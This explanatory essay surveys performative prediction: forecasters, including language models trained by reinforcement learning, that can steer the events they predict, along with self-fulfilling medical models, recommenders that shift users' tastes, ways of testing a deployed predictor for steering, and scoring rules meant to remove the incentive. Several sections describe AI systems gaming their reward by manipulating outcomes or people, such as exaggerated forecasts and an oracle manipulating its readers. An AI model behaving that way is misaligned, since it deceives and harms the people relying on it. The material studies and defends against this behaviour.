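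Drift can even favour the more predictable outcome without anyone rewarding predictability. In another example from the debate, a model predicts either A or B, choosing at random in proportion to how often each has happened. A prediction of A comes true 99% of the time and a prediction of B always does. Each time the model refits to the latest results, it predicts A 1% less often than before, and after 500 refits it predicts A less than 1% of the time. If both predictions always came true, the proportions would not tend to change, even if A's details were much harder to predict than B's.

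This drift does not always end at the forecast with the lowest loss. The pollster who keeps refitting ends at 78%, although announcing 70% would score better. But when people amplify a forecast, as the commuter does, intermediate forecasts are unstable and the process ends near certainty. Someone who saw only that result could easily mistake it for a learned strategy.

### Language models that forecast events

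Developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding them for accuracy, so whether the models could learn to steer depends on when and how the outcomes are settled. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model with the negative squared error of its forecasts. Jeen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a larger model, and *AlphaBet* also trained the model to search for evidence. All three used events that had already finished, while *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used events that had not yet finished.

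| Work | Model size (parameters) | Training questions | Outcome when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 110,000 | Already settled |
| Jeen and colleagues | 120 billion | About 10,000 | Already settled |
| *AlphaBet* | 106 billion | 1,028, most asked at several dates | Already settled |
| Han and colleagues | Three models, 3 to 8 billion | 500 a day for 8 days | Still open |

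A model cannot increase its reward by steering events that have already happened. *AlphaBet* trains a model on such events, hiding each outcome and letting the model search only articles published before the forecast date. This training cut the model's Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 on later test events. The developers also used finished events to choose among versions of the model, so selection added no incentive to steer either.

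The accompanying proof that honest forecasts earn the most reward relies on the same fact. The proof compares a model's score with the best score possible given the evidence, which it treats as fixed. If forecasts influenced events, a model could also raise that best possible score by making the events more predictable.

Past data can still contain the effects of other people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models may find prediction-market odds in their training data or search results and copy them. If those odds helped cause the events, the model learns from confident forecasts that came true partly because people had published them. It could repeat such forecasts without any incentive to steer.

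#### Exaggeration with other causes

These models can also learn to make extreme forecasts for reasons unrelated to steering. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can approach 0% or 100% when a model trains on the same outcomes many times, and suggests stopping training early.

A detail of the training algorithm can also make forecasts too extreme. *AlphaBet* and *FutureWorld* use group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to each question and rewards each answer for beating the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Under squared error, the scores of forecasts near 70% vary less when the event happens than when it doesn't, so the division gives extra weight to the cases where it happens. By *AlphaBet*'s formula, this would push a model whose answers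 cluster around a correct 70% towards about 84%. The developers left the division out.

An exaggerated forecast scores worse if it cannot affect the event. If it can, the overconfident model may have a lower live error than an honest one, and a developer who selects by live error would keep the overconfident model.

#### Open questions and private forecasts

In *FutureWorld*, the system prepared questions each evening about events due the next day. The models searched the web and gave probabilities. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes and used them to update the models. It discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not find their outcomes. Over eight days, the models' accuracy, Brier loss and calibration generally improved.

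The outcomes were still undecided when the system made its forecasts, but it stored the forecasts for training instead of publishing them, so they could hardly influence events. Publication would not have changed many of the outcomes anyway, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. But a related benchmark includes questions about which words Google will use in its next earnings call, and a speaker who saw a forecast could easily make it true or false. Han and colleagues did not test for steering. They collected roughly 2,600 usable questions in eight days, far fewer than would be needed to find the ticket site's small advantage.

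#### What publication would change

If many people read the forecasts before the outcome, the reward could start to favour steering, but this depends on which answers the training compares. Suppose a model produces four forecasts for one concert, three of 70% and one of 80%, and the site publishes the 80% forecast. The chance of a sell-out rises to 72.5%, and the published forecast has its usual expected error of 0.205. The other three are scored on the same concert, and each has an expected error of 0.200. Training that compares the four answers will discourage the 80% forecast, because all four benefit from the more predictable outcome and the published one is furthest from the actual chance of a sell-out.

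This protection is incomplete. If the response is steep enough to move the outcome more than halfway to the published forecast, that forecast can beat the others, whether it was too high or too low. The protection also disappears if training compares forecasts that led to different outcomes. For example, a company might publish one forecast per concert and reward each forecast for beating the average score at earlier concerts. The 80% forecast would then earn more than the 70% forecast, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

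Each forecast would also have more influence if it were widely read, especially if other forecasting models found it online and copied it. Several apparently independent forecasts could then push an event in the same direction. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes among the problems that still need methods. To test directly whether ordinary training teaches a model to steer, researchers would have to publish the model's forecasts on questions that people can affect, train it on the results, and compare it with a copy whose forecasts stayed private.

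## Checking a deployed predictor for steering

Each morning a baker forecasts that she will sell 60 loaves, bakes that many, and sells them all by evening. Her forecasts are always right, but only because customers cannot buy more loaves than she bakes.

Suppose a baker has 80, 100 or 120 customers a day, with equal probability, and each wants one loaf. If she forecasts and bakes 100, she sells 80 on a third of days and 100 on the rest, so her average squared error is about 133. If she forecasts and bakes 60, she sells all 60 every day and her error is zero. A forecast of no loaves would be just as accurate. An accuracy bonus would encourage her to bake too little, and if she baked 60 each day, a new model fitted to her sales records would forecast 60 again. She can't find the problem by measuring accuracy alone. She has to check something else, such as how early the shelves are empty, or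 bake more than she forecasts on some days.

### Errors that produce no warning

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, unaware that a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots. Her officers record more crime in those areas because more of them are there to see it, so after a month the forecasts look accurate. A second captain uses the forecasts only to share the difficult shifts fairly, and patrols every area as heavily as before. She notices that recorded crime doesn't match the forecasts and starts looking for the fault. A third sends officers away from the hotspots to reduce their stress, and her forecasts fail too.

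The forecasts were equally worthless in all three precincts, but the first captain made them come true and so had no reason to investigate. King and Mertens call such mistakes "errors without error signals". These errors can also grow, because she will probably trust the next forecasts more, and if the developers retrain the system on her crime records, it will learn where she sent her patrols.

Sometimes the outcomes cannot reveal the mistake. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a coma patient whose brain tests predict a poor outcome. The doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies. He might have died anyway or recovered with treatment, and the hospital's records would look the same in both cases. If doctors always withdraw life support after a poor result, the test will have a perfect record on those patients even if it is useless.

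*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This helps, but doctors may have continued treatment because they saw signs of hope, so these patients could have had better chances than others with poor predictions. King and Mertens prefer control groups in which nobody uses the predictions, though they acknowledge that practical decisions often cannot wait for a controlled study.

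### Medical models that do harm and still look accurate

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a medical model can harm patients without its accuracy falling. In their main example, a cancer centre has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

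Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Those with slow-growing tumours have a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. Those with fast-growing tumours have a 50% chance with radiotherapy and a 30% chance without it.

The usual measure of a medical model's accuracy is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

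| | Before the model | With the model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average squared error | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The model causes twenty extra deaths, and the AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. The squared error doesn't change at first, because a forecast of 50% has the same error whatever happens. Once the centre retrains the model, the squared error improves as well.

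Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC cannot fall in such a case if the centre reserves treatment for patients with good forecasts and the treatment harms neither group. The model is harmful if the centre previously treated everyone and the group that loses treatment was benefiting from it. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so a model that passes a validation study can still be harmful.

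#### When worse accuracy is a good sign

Now suppose the centre had given nobody radiotherapy before it adopted the model, then used the model to give it to the patients with the worst forecasts. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would rise from 30% to 50%, saving twenty lives. The AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups' outcomes would be closer together. If the centre then withdrew the model because its accuracy had fallen, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would return to 30%.

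Whether a change in AUC is good news therefore depends on whom doctors treated before and whom the model selects:

| Model selects for treatment | Previous practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good forecasts | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with poor forecasts | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
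| Patients with poor forecasts | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table works because only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC shows whether that group moved away from the other or towards it. This requires exactly two groups of patients, an earlier policy that treated everyone alike, and the same mix of patients before and after. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking whether an existing model, introduced without proper testing, may have done harm. They also simulated a range of treatment effects and found that a harmful model's AUC could rise even when the effects were not extreme, in some cases by more than 0.1.

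A calibration check would have detected the change in the radiotherapy example, since the model forecast 50% survival and only 30% of the patients survived. But it would also have flagged the model that saved twenty lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both on past data and after deployment has either changed no one's treatment or changed treatment without affecting outcomes, so a hospital that requires both would rule out any model that improves outcomes.

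Retraining a model restores its calibration, but doesn't restore treatment to patients who were denied it because of the model's predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and die. The retrained model gives such patients a 0% chance. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would never find out.

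#### The tests they recommend

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers can use the model and the rest cannot. Comparing average outcomes between the two groups' patients then shows whether using the model helped. This is more reliable than comparing outcomes before and after deployment, because other things may also have changed over that time.

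Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they can be expensive and take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them consistently and accuracy falls, the model may be preventing the events it predicts.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) gives a method for using an earlier trial to bound an untested model's effect when a full trial of every new version is impractical. One of its assumptions is that correct predictions do no harm, which may fail if doctors act against them.

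Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring plans of the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency centred on predictive performance. This is a weaker check, because predictive performance would have improved in the radiotherapy example.

### Whether recommenders make people predictable

Nobody rewarded the model in the radiotherapy example for changing outcomes, but the owners of recommenders (systems that choose what to show people online) often reward them for what users do next. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a recommender rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by changing its users so their clicks are easier to predict. He thought this could push people towards extreme political views, because people with such views click more predictably.

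The incentive is plausible, but it differs from a reward for accuracy because the site is rewarded for clicks. Suppose a site can show one item a day to a user who wants football on half of days, at random, and cooking on the rest. The site gets a click half the time. If the user comes to want football every day, it gets a click every time. But a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable and is worthless to the site. So Russell's argument applies only where making users more predictable also makes them click more.

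#### Estimating the change before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' tastes. The paper tested the idea on simulated users because researchers cannot observe real people's tastes directly. The simulation represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users chose more consistently when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there.

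One recommender recommended what users would like immediately. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction, and a third did the same with a penalty for changing users' tastes. The researchers scored each recommender by how much users valued the items they chose. They then scored the same items by the tastes users started with, and by the tastes users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

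| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items its users would not originally have valued. It drove their tastes into one small region of the circle. The short-term recommender had a weaker effect of the same kind, although it did not plan ahead.

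These scores use the simulated users' true tastes, which a real company would not have. The researchers therefore trained a second model to infer tastes from 7,500 histories of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how tastes would change. Its estimates ranked the recommenders with and without the penalty correctly, but overestimated the total of the three scores for the one without, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. When the researchers also trained that recommender on the estimated users instead of the true ones, the estimate was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. A company could use this method to compare recommenders, but a good estimated score would not prove that a recommender is safe.

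Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which a recommender benefits from changing users' tastes, so their results do not show that real recommenders change tastes. Their method also assumes a known rule for how people choose between items, though it still worked when that rule was somewhat wrong.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to using random recommendations as the standard for a natural change in taste, because some people want their tastes to change. One author, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, but a recommender that taught him to like them would score badly against a random one. Ashton and Franklin would ask people which changes they welcome, but admit that a recommender might learn to change those wishes too.

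#### Field evidence

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a feed can change people. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, users who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people supported.

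Bocconi University's account of the experiment describes an earlier study in which researchers turned off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on political attitudes. The two results may be compatible, because exposure to X's algorithm had a lasting effect on which accounts people followed, and turning an algorithm off does not undo that.

This supports part of Russell's claim, because a system built to increase engagement also changed what people thought. But a shift in average opinion doesn't mean that each person became easier to predict, or that the shift improved the algorithm's performance.

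*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) found contrary evidence at Netflix. It used a model of viewers' choices, checked with a randomised experiment, to estimate what people would watch under other recommendation systems. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by an estimated 16% and hardly make viewing more diverse. Viewing was much more diverse under Netflix's current system than it would be under simpler ones, such as a ranking by popularity.

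The Netflix study also separates the effect of knowing viewers' tastes from the effect of influencing what they watch. Recommending a title to an average viewer roughly triples the chance that they watch it, so recommendations partly cause the viewing they predict. But choosing the right viewers for each title explains seven times as much of the difference in viewing, which is evidence that the recommender doesn't succeed mainly by pushing people. The study doesn't show, however, whether years of recommendations helped form the tastes that the system now predicts so well.

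Outsiders can rarely investigate such long-term effects. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) asked whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder for users to change their preferences, but only Amazon has the full data on what the system recommended and why.

### Other causes of narrowing

A site's users may watch a smaller range of things each year because the predictor is steering them, but popularity can also have this effect. Popular items appear higher on the page, so more people choose them and they become more popular still. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, small social cues of this kind were enough to produce arbitrary hits. This feedback makes different people's choices more alike, whereas Russell claims that steering makes each person's choices more predictable.

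A recommender can also narrow what it shows because it learns only from its own recommendations. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found an example by accident on a large short-video platform. The platform wanted people to sleep more, so it chose a group of users at random and, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted videos to them of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and their use was still higher several weeks after the campaign ended.

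Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender had rarely shown some of these users celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that they liked such videos. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more of them. Before the campaign, the recommender was like the baker, who never finds out whether anyone would buy a sixty-first loaf.

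The narrow feed had been reducing engagement on the platform, so this was a failure to learn rather than successful steering. Luo and colleagues looked at which users responded and how their feeds changed, and consider discovery a better explanation than the campaign giving people a new taste for celebrity videos. As Ashton and Franklin point out, it is hard to tell from behaviour whether a system has learned about its users or changed them.

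One useful test is to offer some users a wide, random selection for a while. If their choices broaden at once, only the feed was narrow. If they still choose from a smaller range than similar users who never used the recommender, their tastes may really have narrowed. Even then, the recommender might have narrowed them without being rewarded for it. To test for that reward, the company would have to train two copies of the system on similar data, one that can gain from users' later behaviour and one that cannot, much as Krueger and colleagues did with their simulated news site.

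### A procedure for testing a live predictor

Before the test, the owner should decide what counts as using a prediction, because doctors and users can ignore predictions. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) compares care without a model to four ways of using one. Clinicians either follow the model's recommendations strictly or adjust them, and in each case they may or may not be able to give the treatment they intend. If doctors with access to a model never open it, a trial that finds no effect does not show whether its predictions would have an effect if used.

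#### Randomise or withhold some predictions

The simplest test is to withhold predictions for a randomly chosen group. The system still stores a forecast for everyone in the group, but nobody sees it or acts on it. Fybish and Susnjak note that if such a group gets standard care whatever the model predicts, its outcomes also provide clean data for retraining.

If people in the two groups influence each other, it is better to randomise whole clinics, schools or cities. A doctor who has learned from a model's warnings may treat all her patients differently, including those she gets no warnings about. Each group also needs its own copy of any model that keeps learning. Otherwise, as the sleep campaign suggests, data from one group could change what the other group sees.

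A company that will not switch its predictor off can instead withhold updates from some users. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes how Netflix did this in 2025 by keeping a control group on the old version of its recommender. This measures the effect of the updates but not the influence of the whole system.

*Actions Have Consequences* proposes a test that can detect influence before anyone has trained a model. Researchers toss a coin to give each case a prediction of yes or no, then compare the outcomes. If the event happens at rates a and b in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each is roughly

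$$N = 3.84\times\frac{(a+b)(2-a-b)}{2(a-b)^2}.$$

For the lender whose predictions move defaults from 10% to 20%, this gives about 98 borrowers per group. For a ticket site that moves sell-outs from 70% to 72.5%, it gives about 2,500 concerts per group. With groups of these sizes, the test would detect the effect only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes twice as many cases. The test also relies on predictions affecting everyone in the same way. If a warning helped half the pupils and discouraged the other half equally, the test would show no effect.

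Some forecasts don't allow any such comparison. If a newspaper predicts a run on the country's largest bank, there is no comparable bank for which it could withhold the prediction.

#### Compare outcomes and their variance

The owner should compare both how often the event happens in each group and how much outcomes vary among similar cases. Suppose stronger pupils have a 70% chance of passing an exam and weaker pupils a 30% chance. If publishing the forecasts moves these to 72.5% and 27.5%, half of all pupils still pass and the overall variance is still 0.25. But the variance within each group of pupils falls from 0.21 to 0.199, so each pupil's result becomes easier to predict.

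#### Compare with a hidden forecaster

A second forecaster, whose forecasts nobody sees until the events are over, helps to explain a good score. It should have the same information as the public forecaster and learn separately from the results in each group. Suppose 70% of concerts sell out when the ticket site publishes nothing, and 72.5% when it announces 80%. With enough data, the expected squared errors would be:

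| | Sell-out rate | Site's error | Hidden forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast withheld | 70% | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| Forecast of 80% published | 72.5% | 0.205 | 0.199 |

The hidden forecaster cannot influence the concerts, so the fall in its error from 0.210 to 0.199 shows how much easier the outcome became to predict. When the site's forecast is public, the site's error is 0.006 higher than the hidden forecaster's because the site exaggerates. Someone who saw only the site's error of 0.205 might think the site forecasts slightly better than an honest rival with an error of 0.210.

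The site might be exaggerating because it learned that exaggerating is rewarded, or because it is overconfident. To find out, its owner could train a copy only on concerts whose forecasts stayed private. If the copy also predicts 80%, the reward for steering is not needed to explain the exaggeration.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Outcomes are almost the same with and without the forecast, in a large test | The forecast has little average effect, so its accuracy comes mainly from knowledge |
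| Outcomes differ, but their variance among similar cases does not fall | The forecast influences events without making them easier to predict |
| Variance falls when the forecast is public | The forecast makes events easier to predict, whether or not training rewarded this |
| Variance falls more when training or selection uses live scores than when it does not | The reward for live accuracy is producing steering |

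#### Judge welfare separately

These results don't show whether the predictor does good or harm, so the owner should choose a measure of this before the test begins, such as survival, graduations or the number of customers who left without bread, and compare it across the same groups.

Engagement is a poor measure of whether a recommender benefits its users. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports research in which people looked for content that matched their values but reacted to content that provoked or offended them. A feed that learned from those reactions would predict its users' behaviour well but still show them things they didn't want. It would be better to ask users in both groups, some months later, whether they are glad about what they watched and any change in their tastes.

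## Removing the reward for steering

If these tests show that the ticket site's model steers, its owner could retrain it with a stop-gradient, so that no single update rewards it for moving outcomes. But picking the model with the best live score would reward steering again, and a stop-gradient can't be applied to a human forecaster who is paid by score. Changing what earns a good score would be a more thorough fix.

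### Changing the scoring rule

After announcing 80%, the ticket site has a stake of 0.6 in a sell-out, because selling out lowers its squared error from 0.64 to 0.04. Other proper scoring rules create different stakes. If s(p) is the difference that the event makes to the forecaster's score after a forecast of p, then under any smooth rule a best forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{s(p)}{s'(p)}.$$

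As before, the left side is the misstatement. The rate at which the stake grows with the forecast, s′(p), also determines how heavily the rule penalises small errors. For squared error, s(p) is 2p − 1 and s′(p) is 2, which gives the earlier equation. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the misstatement unchanged, because it multiplies both s and s′ by ten.

Shrinking the misstatement requires the ratio s/s′ to be small at every probability. Oesterheld and colleagues used an exponential stake, s(p) = e^{kp}, for which the ratio is always 1/k. The forecaster receives e^{kp}(1/k + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^{kp}(1/k − p) if it doesn't. They proved that for yes-or-no events with a known limit on the slope of the response, a large enough k brings the best forecast as close to the true probability as the designer wants.

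For the ticket site, whose slope is 0.25, setting k to 25 limits the misstatement to one percentage point. The site's best announcement is then 71.3%, and 70.3% of such concerts sell out. Under squared error, its best announcement is 80%, and 72.5% sell out.

However, the penalties under this rule vary enormously. The penalty for a one-point error is e^{20}, or about 485 million, times as large when the true chance is 90% as when it is 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They warn that a model trained this way might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half.

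Under the exponential rule, the forecaster also always gains if the event happens. In the newspaper example, with its fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, the best forecast of a bank run with k = 25 is about 94%, which makes the true chance about 93%. Reversing the rule, so that the forecaster always gains if there is no run, makes the best forecast 8% and the true chance about 9%. A designer can therefore use the rule to favour the better outcome, but has to judge in advance which outcome that is.

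#### Three or more outcomes

No proper scoring rule can give the same guarantee for three or more outcomes. Each possible forecast of three outcomes is a point on a triangle. The score that an honest forecaster would expect at each point can be drawn as the height of a surface above the triangle, with contour lines joining points of equal height. A forecaster who misreports by a short distance along a nearly straight contour loses very little. If that error also moves the true probabilities uphill, the forecaster gains more than it loses. Forecasts of a yes-or-no event lie on a line, so there is no contour to misreport along.

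Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every proper scoring rule has a contour with a stretch straight enough for this to work. Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions doesn't help, because the sum of three proper scores is also a proper score.

The theorem rules out a perfect rule, but a good enough one may still exist. Oesterheld and colleagues' proof shows that when the sensitivity is small, an error of only about 0.013 times the sensitivity is unavoidable. With a sensitivity of 0.25, that is like moving about a fifth of a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another. The proof doesn't provide a rule whose error is close to this limit.

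### Taking the variance out of the score

Another approach penalises only the misstatement, so that a more predictable outcome no longer improves the score. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* does something similar by adding audits to its model, and constructs a simple class of rules that remove the incentive to manipulate. But an auditor needs a way to find the true probability, which can't be determined from a single outcome.

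Boeken and colleagues estimate the misstatement from several similar cases that received the same forecast. If a share r of n cases ends in the event after a forecast of p, their estimate of the squared misstatement is

$$(r-p)^2-\frac{r(1-r)}{n-1}.$$

The second term subtracts the part of the gap that chance alone would produce on average. With two cases, the formula reduces to multiplying the two errors together instead of squaring one of them. If the site announces 80% for two similar concerts, its penalty is 0.04 if both sell out, 0.64 if neither does and −0.16 if only one does. When the true chance is 72.5%, the average penalty is 0.0056, the square of the 0.075 misstatement. Luck cancels out on average because it affects the two concerts independently, but the exaggeration remains because it affects both.

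An honest forecast of 70% has an average penalty of zero. Exaggerating therefore leaves the site 0.0056 worse off, whereas under squared error it leaves the site 0.005 better off. The method also works for more than two outcomes, because the theorem above covers only rules that score each forecast against a single outcome.

The scores are right on average even with two cases, but individual scores are very noisy. Boeken and colleagues compared estimates on simulated data with 2 to 46 observations and found that simpler versions, which use the observed frequencies without the correction, were biased in small samples.

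The cases also have to be alike. Suppose one concert has a 60% chance of selling out and the other has an 80% chance. Forecasting 70% for both gives an average penalty of −0.01, which is lower than the zero for two honest forecasts, so the site would gain by hiding the difference. One-off events, such as a run on a country's largest bank, have no similar cases.

All fixed points have an expected penalty of zero, so the newspaper would have no reason to prefer a 90% chance of a run to a 10% chance, and no reason to avoid it.

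### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

A forecast that nobody reads can't influence the event it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) used this fact in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* to design a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and they worried that a very capable one might use its answers to manipulate its readers.

Before anyone reads an answer, a random draw decides whether to hide it. In the rare cases where the answer stays hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasures, an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and its session ends, and only then do people read the answer. If I is 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward for an answer o about a quantity F is

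$$R=I\cdot S(F,o).$$

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden, and then the answer has no effect on F. Its best answer is therefore the average value of F when the answer is hidden. Since it doesn't know which answers will stay hidden, it has to give that same answer every time, including when people read it.

As a result, the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answers. In the election example, it would announce the private figure of 90% and have no incentive to correct it, even though publishing that figure lowers the favourite's chance to 64%.

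Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read a forecast, the company's profit was a fixed number between 0 and 25. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network forecasts 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

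Whether this is a defect depends on what people want to know. The health ministry wants to know how likely an outbreak is if it does nothing. An answer of 80% is useful even though the ministry then acts on it and makes it wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings in general, which people hope to prove wrong by acting on them. But a driver choosing a route needs to know how long the trip will take after other drivers have seen the forecast.

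The method has several practical requirements:

- Someone has to be able to check the outcome without the answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, doctors must actually test the treatment after an erasure.
- Nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle would otherwise predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.
- The automatic scoring system must be secure against manipulation.
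- The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it takes a hundred questions to produce one training example.

An owner who already withholds some forecasts to test for steering could also use those cases for training. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions at once and adding up the scores, to make better use of each occasion when forecasts are withheld.

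*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the system uses for planning. Real users then never lose an answer, but the forecasts depend on how well that model represents a world in which no one sees them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that must choose from a short list of safe answers. The list limits how much damage an answer can do, but the oracle is still rewarded for steering because people always read its answer. They warn against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely possibility would make it likely. For instance, an oracle rewarded for picking next week's best-performing share could name one that investors would then rush to buy.

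### Asking for a forecast of each action's result

When a forecast matters because someone acts on it, the forecaster can predict the result of each possible action instead of giving a single forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast is correct for these patients, and the one with the lowest expected error is 70%, so they don't get the extra care. The pair of forecasts "90% without extra care, 20% with it" is correct whatever the hospital decides.

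Boeken and colleagues proved that this works in general if the stated actions account for all of the forecast's influence. If they don't, there may be no correct forecast even for a given action. A prediction that frightens patients, for example, could affect their survival under either kind of care.

#### Why one forecaster can still lie

Having a correct answer available doesn't mean that the forecaster will give it. As in the advertising example, a forecaster can gain by understating the better option. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments by picking the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 20%. Under the log score, counted here so that higher is better, an honest forecaster expects

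$$0.5\ln 0.5+0.5\ln 0.5\approx -0.69.$$

If the forecaster instead reports 10% for the first treatment and 20% for the second, the doctor chooses the second and the expected score rises to

$$0.2\ln 0.2+0.8\ln 0.8\approx -0.50.$$

Othman and Sandholm proved that, when the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success, this problem affects every symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats the possible outcomes alike. They also proved it for a well-known family of asymmetric rules. Some differentiable rules avoid the problem, and Othman and Sandholm constructed one.

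#### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues proposed a solution in 2011, which Boeken and colleagues and Hudson both describe. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If the doctor uses the preferred treatment 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, scores for the other treatment count twenty times as much. The forecaster's expected total is then

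$$\sum_a P(a)\,\frac{S_a}{P(a)}=\sum_a S_a,$$

where P(a) is the probability of action a and S_a is the expected score of the forecast for it. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them. Honest forecasts for the two treatments have a total expected score of about −1.19. Reporting 10% for the first treatment lowers the total to −1.70.

The division is essential because without it a forecaster can still reduce their expected error by misreporting. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a decision-maker picks an action at random a third of the time but scores the forecasts by ordinary squared error. An honest forecaster has an expected error of about 0.24, and one who misreports to get the more predictable action chosen has an expected error of about 0.22.

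Choosing at random gives some patients the worse treatment. Under the 95% rule, 1.5 fewer patients per hundred recover, and the harm would be much greater if some actions were catastrophic. Making bad actions rarer reduces this harm but makes the scores more erratic, since an action taken one time in a thousand has its score multiplied by a thousand. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices.

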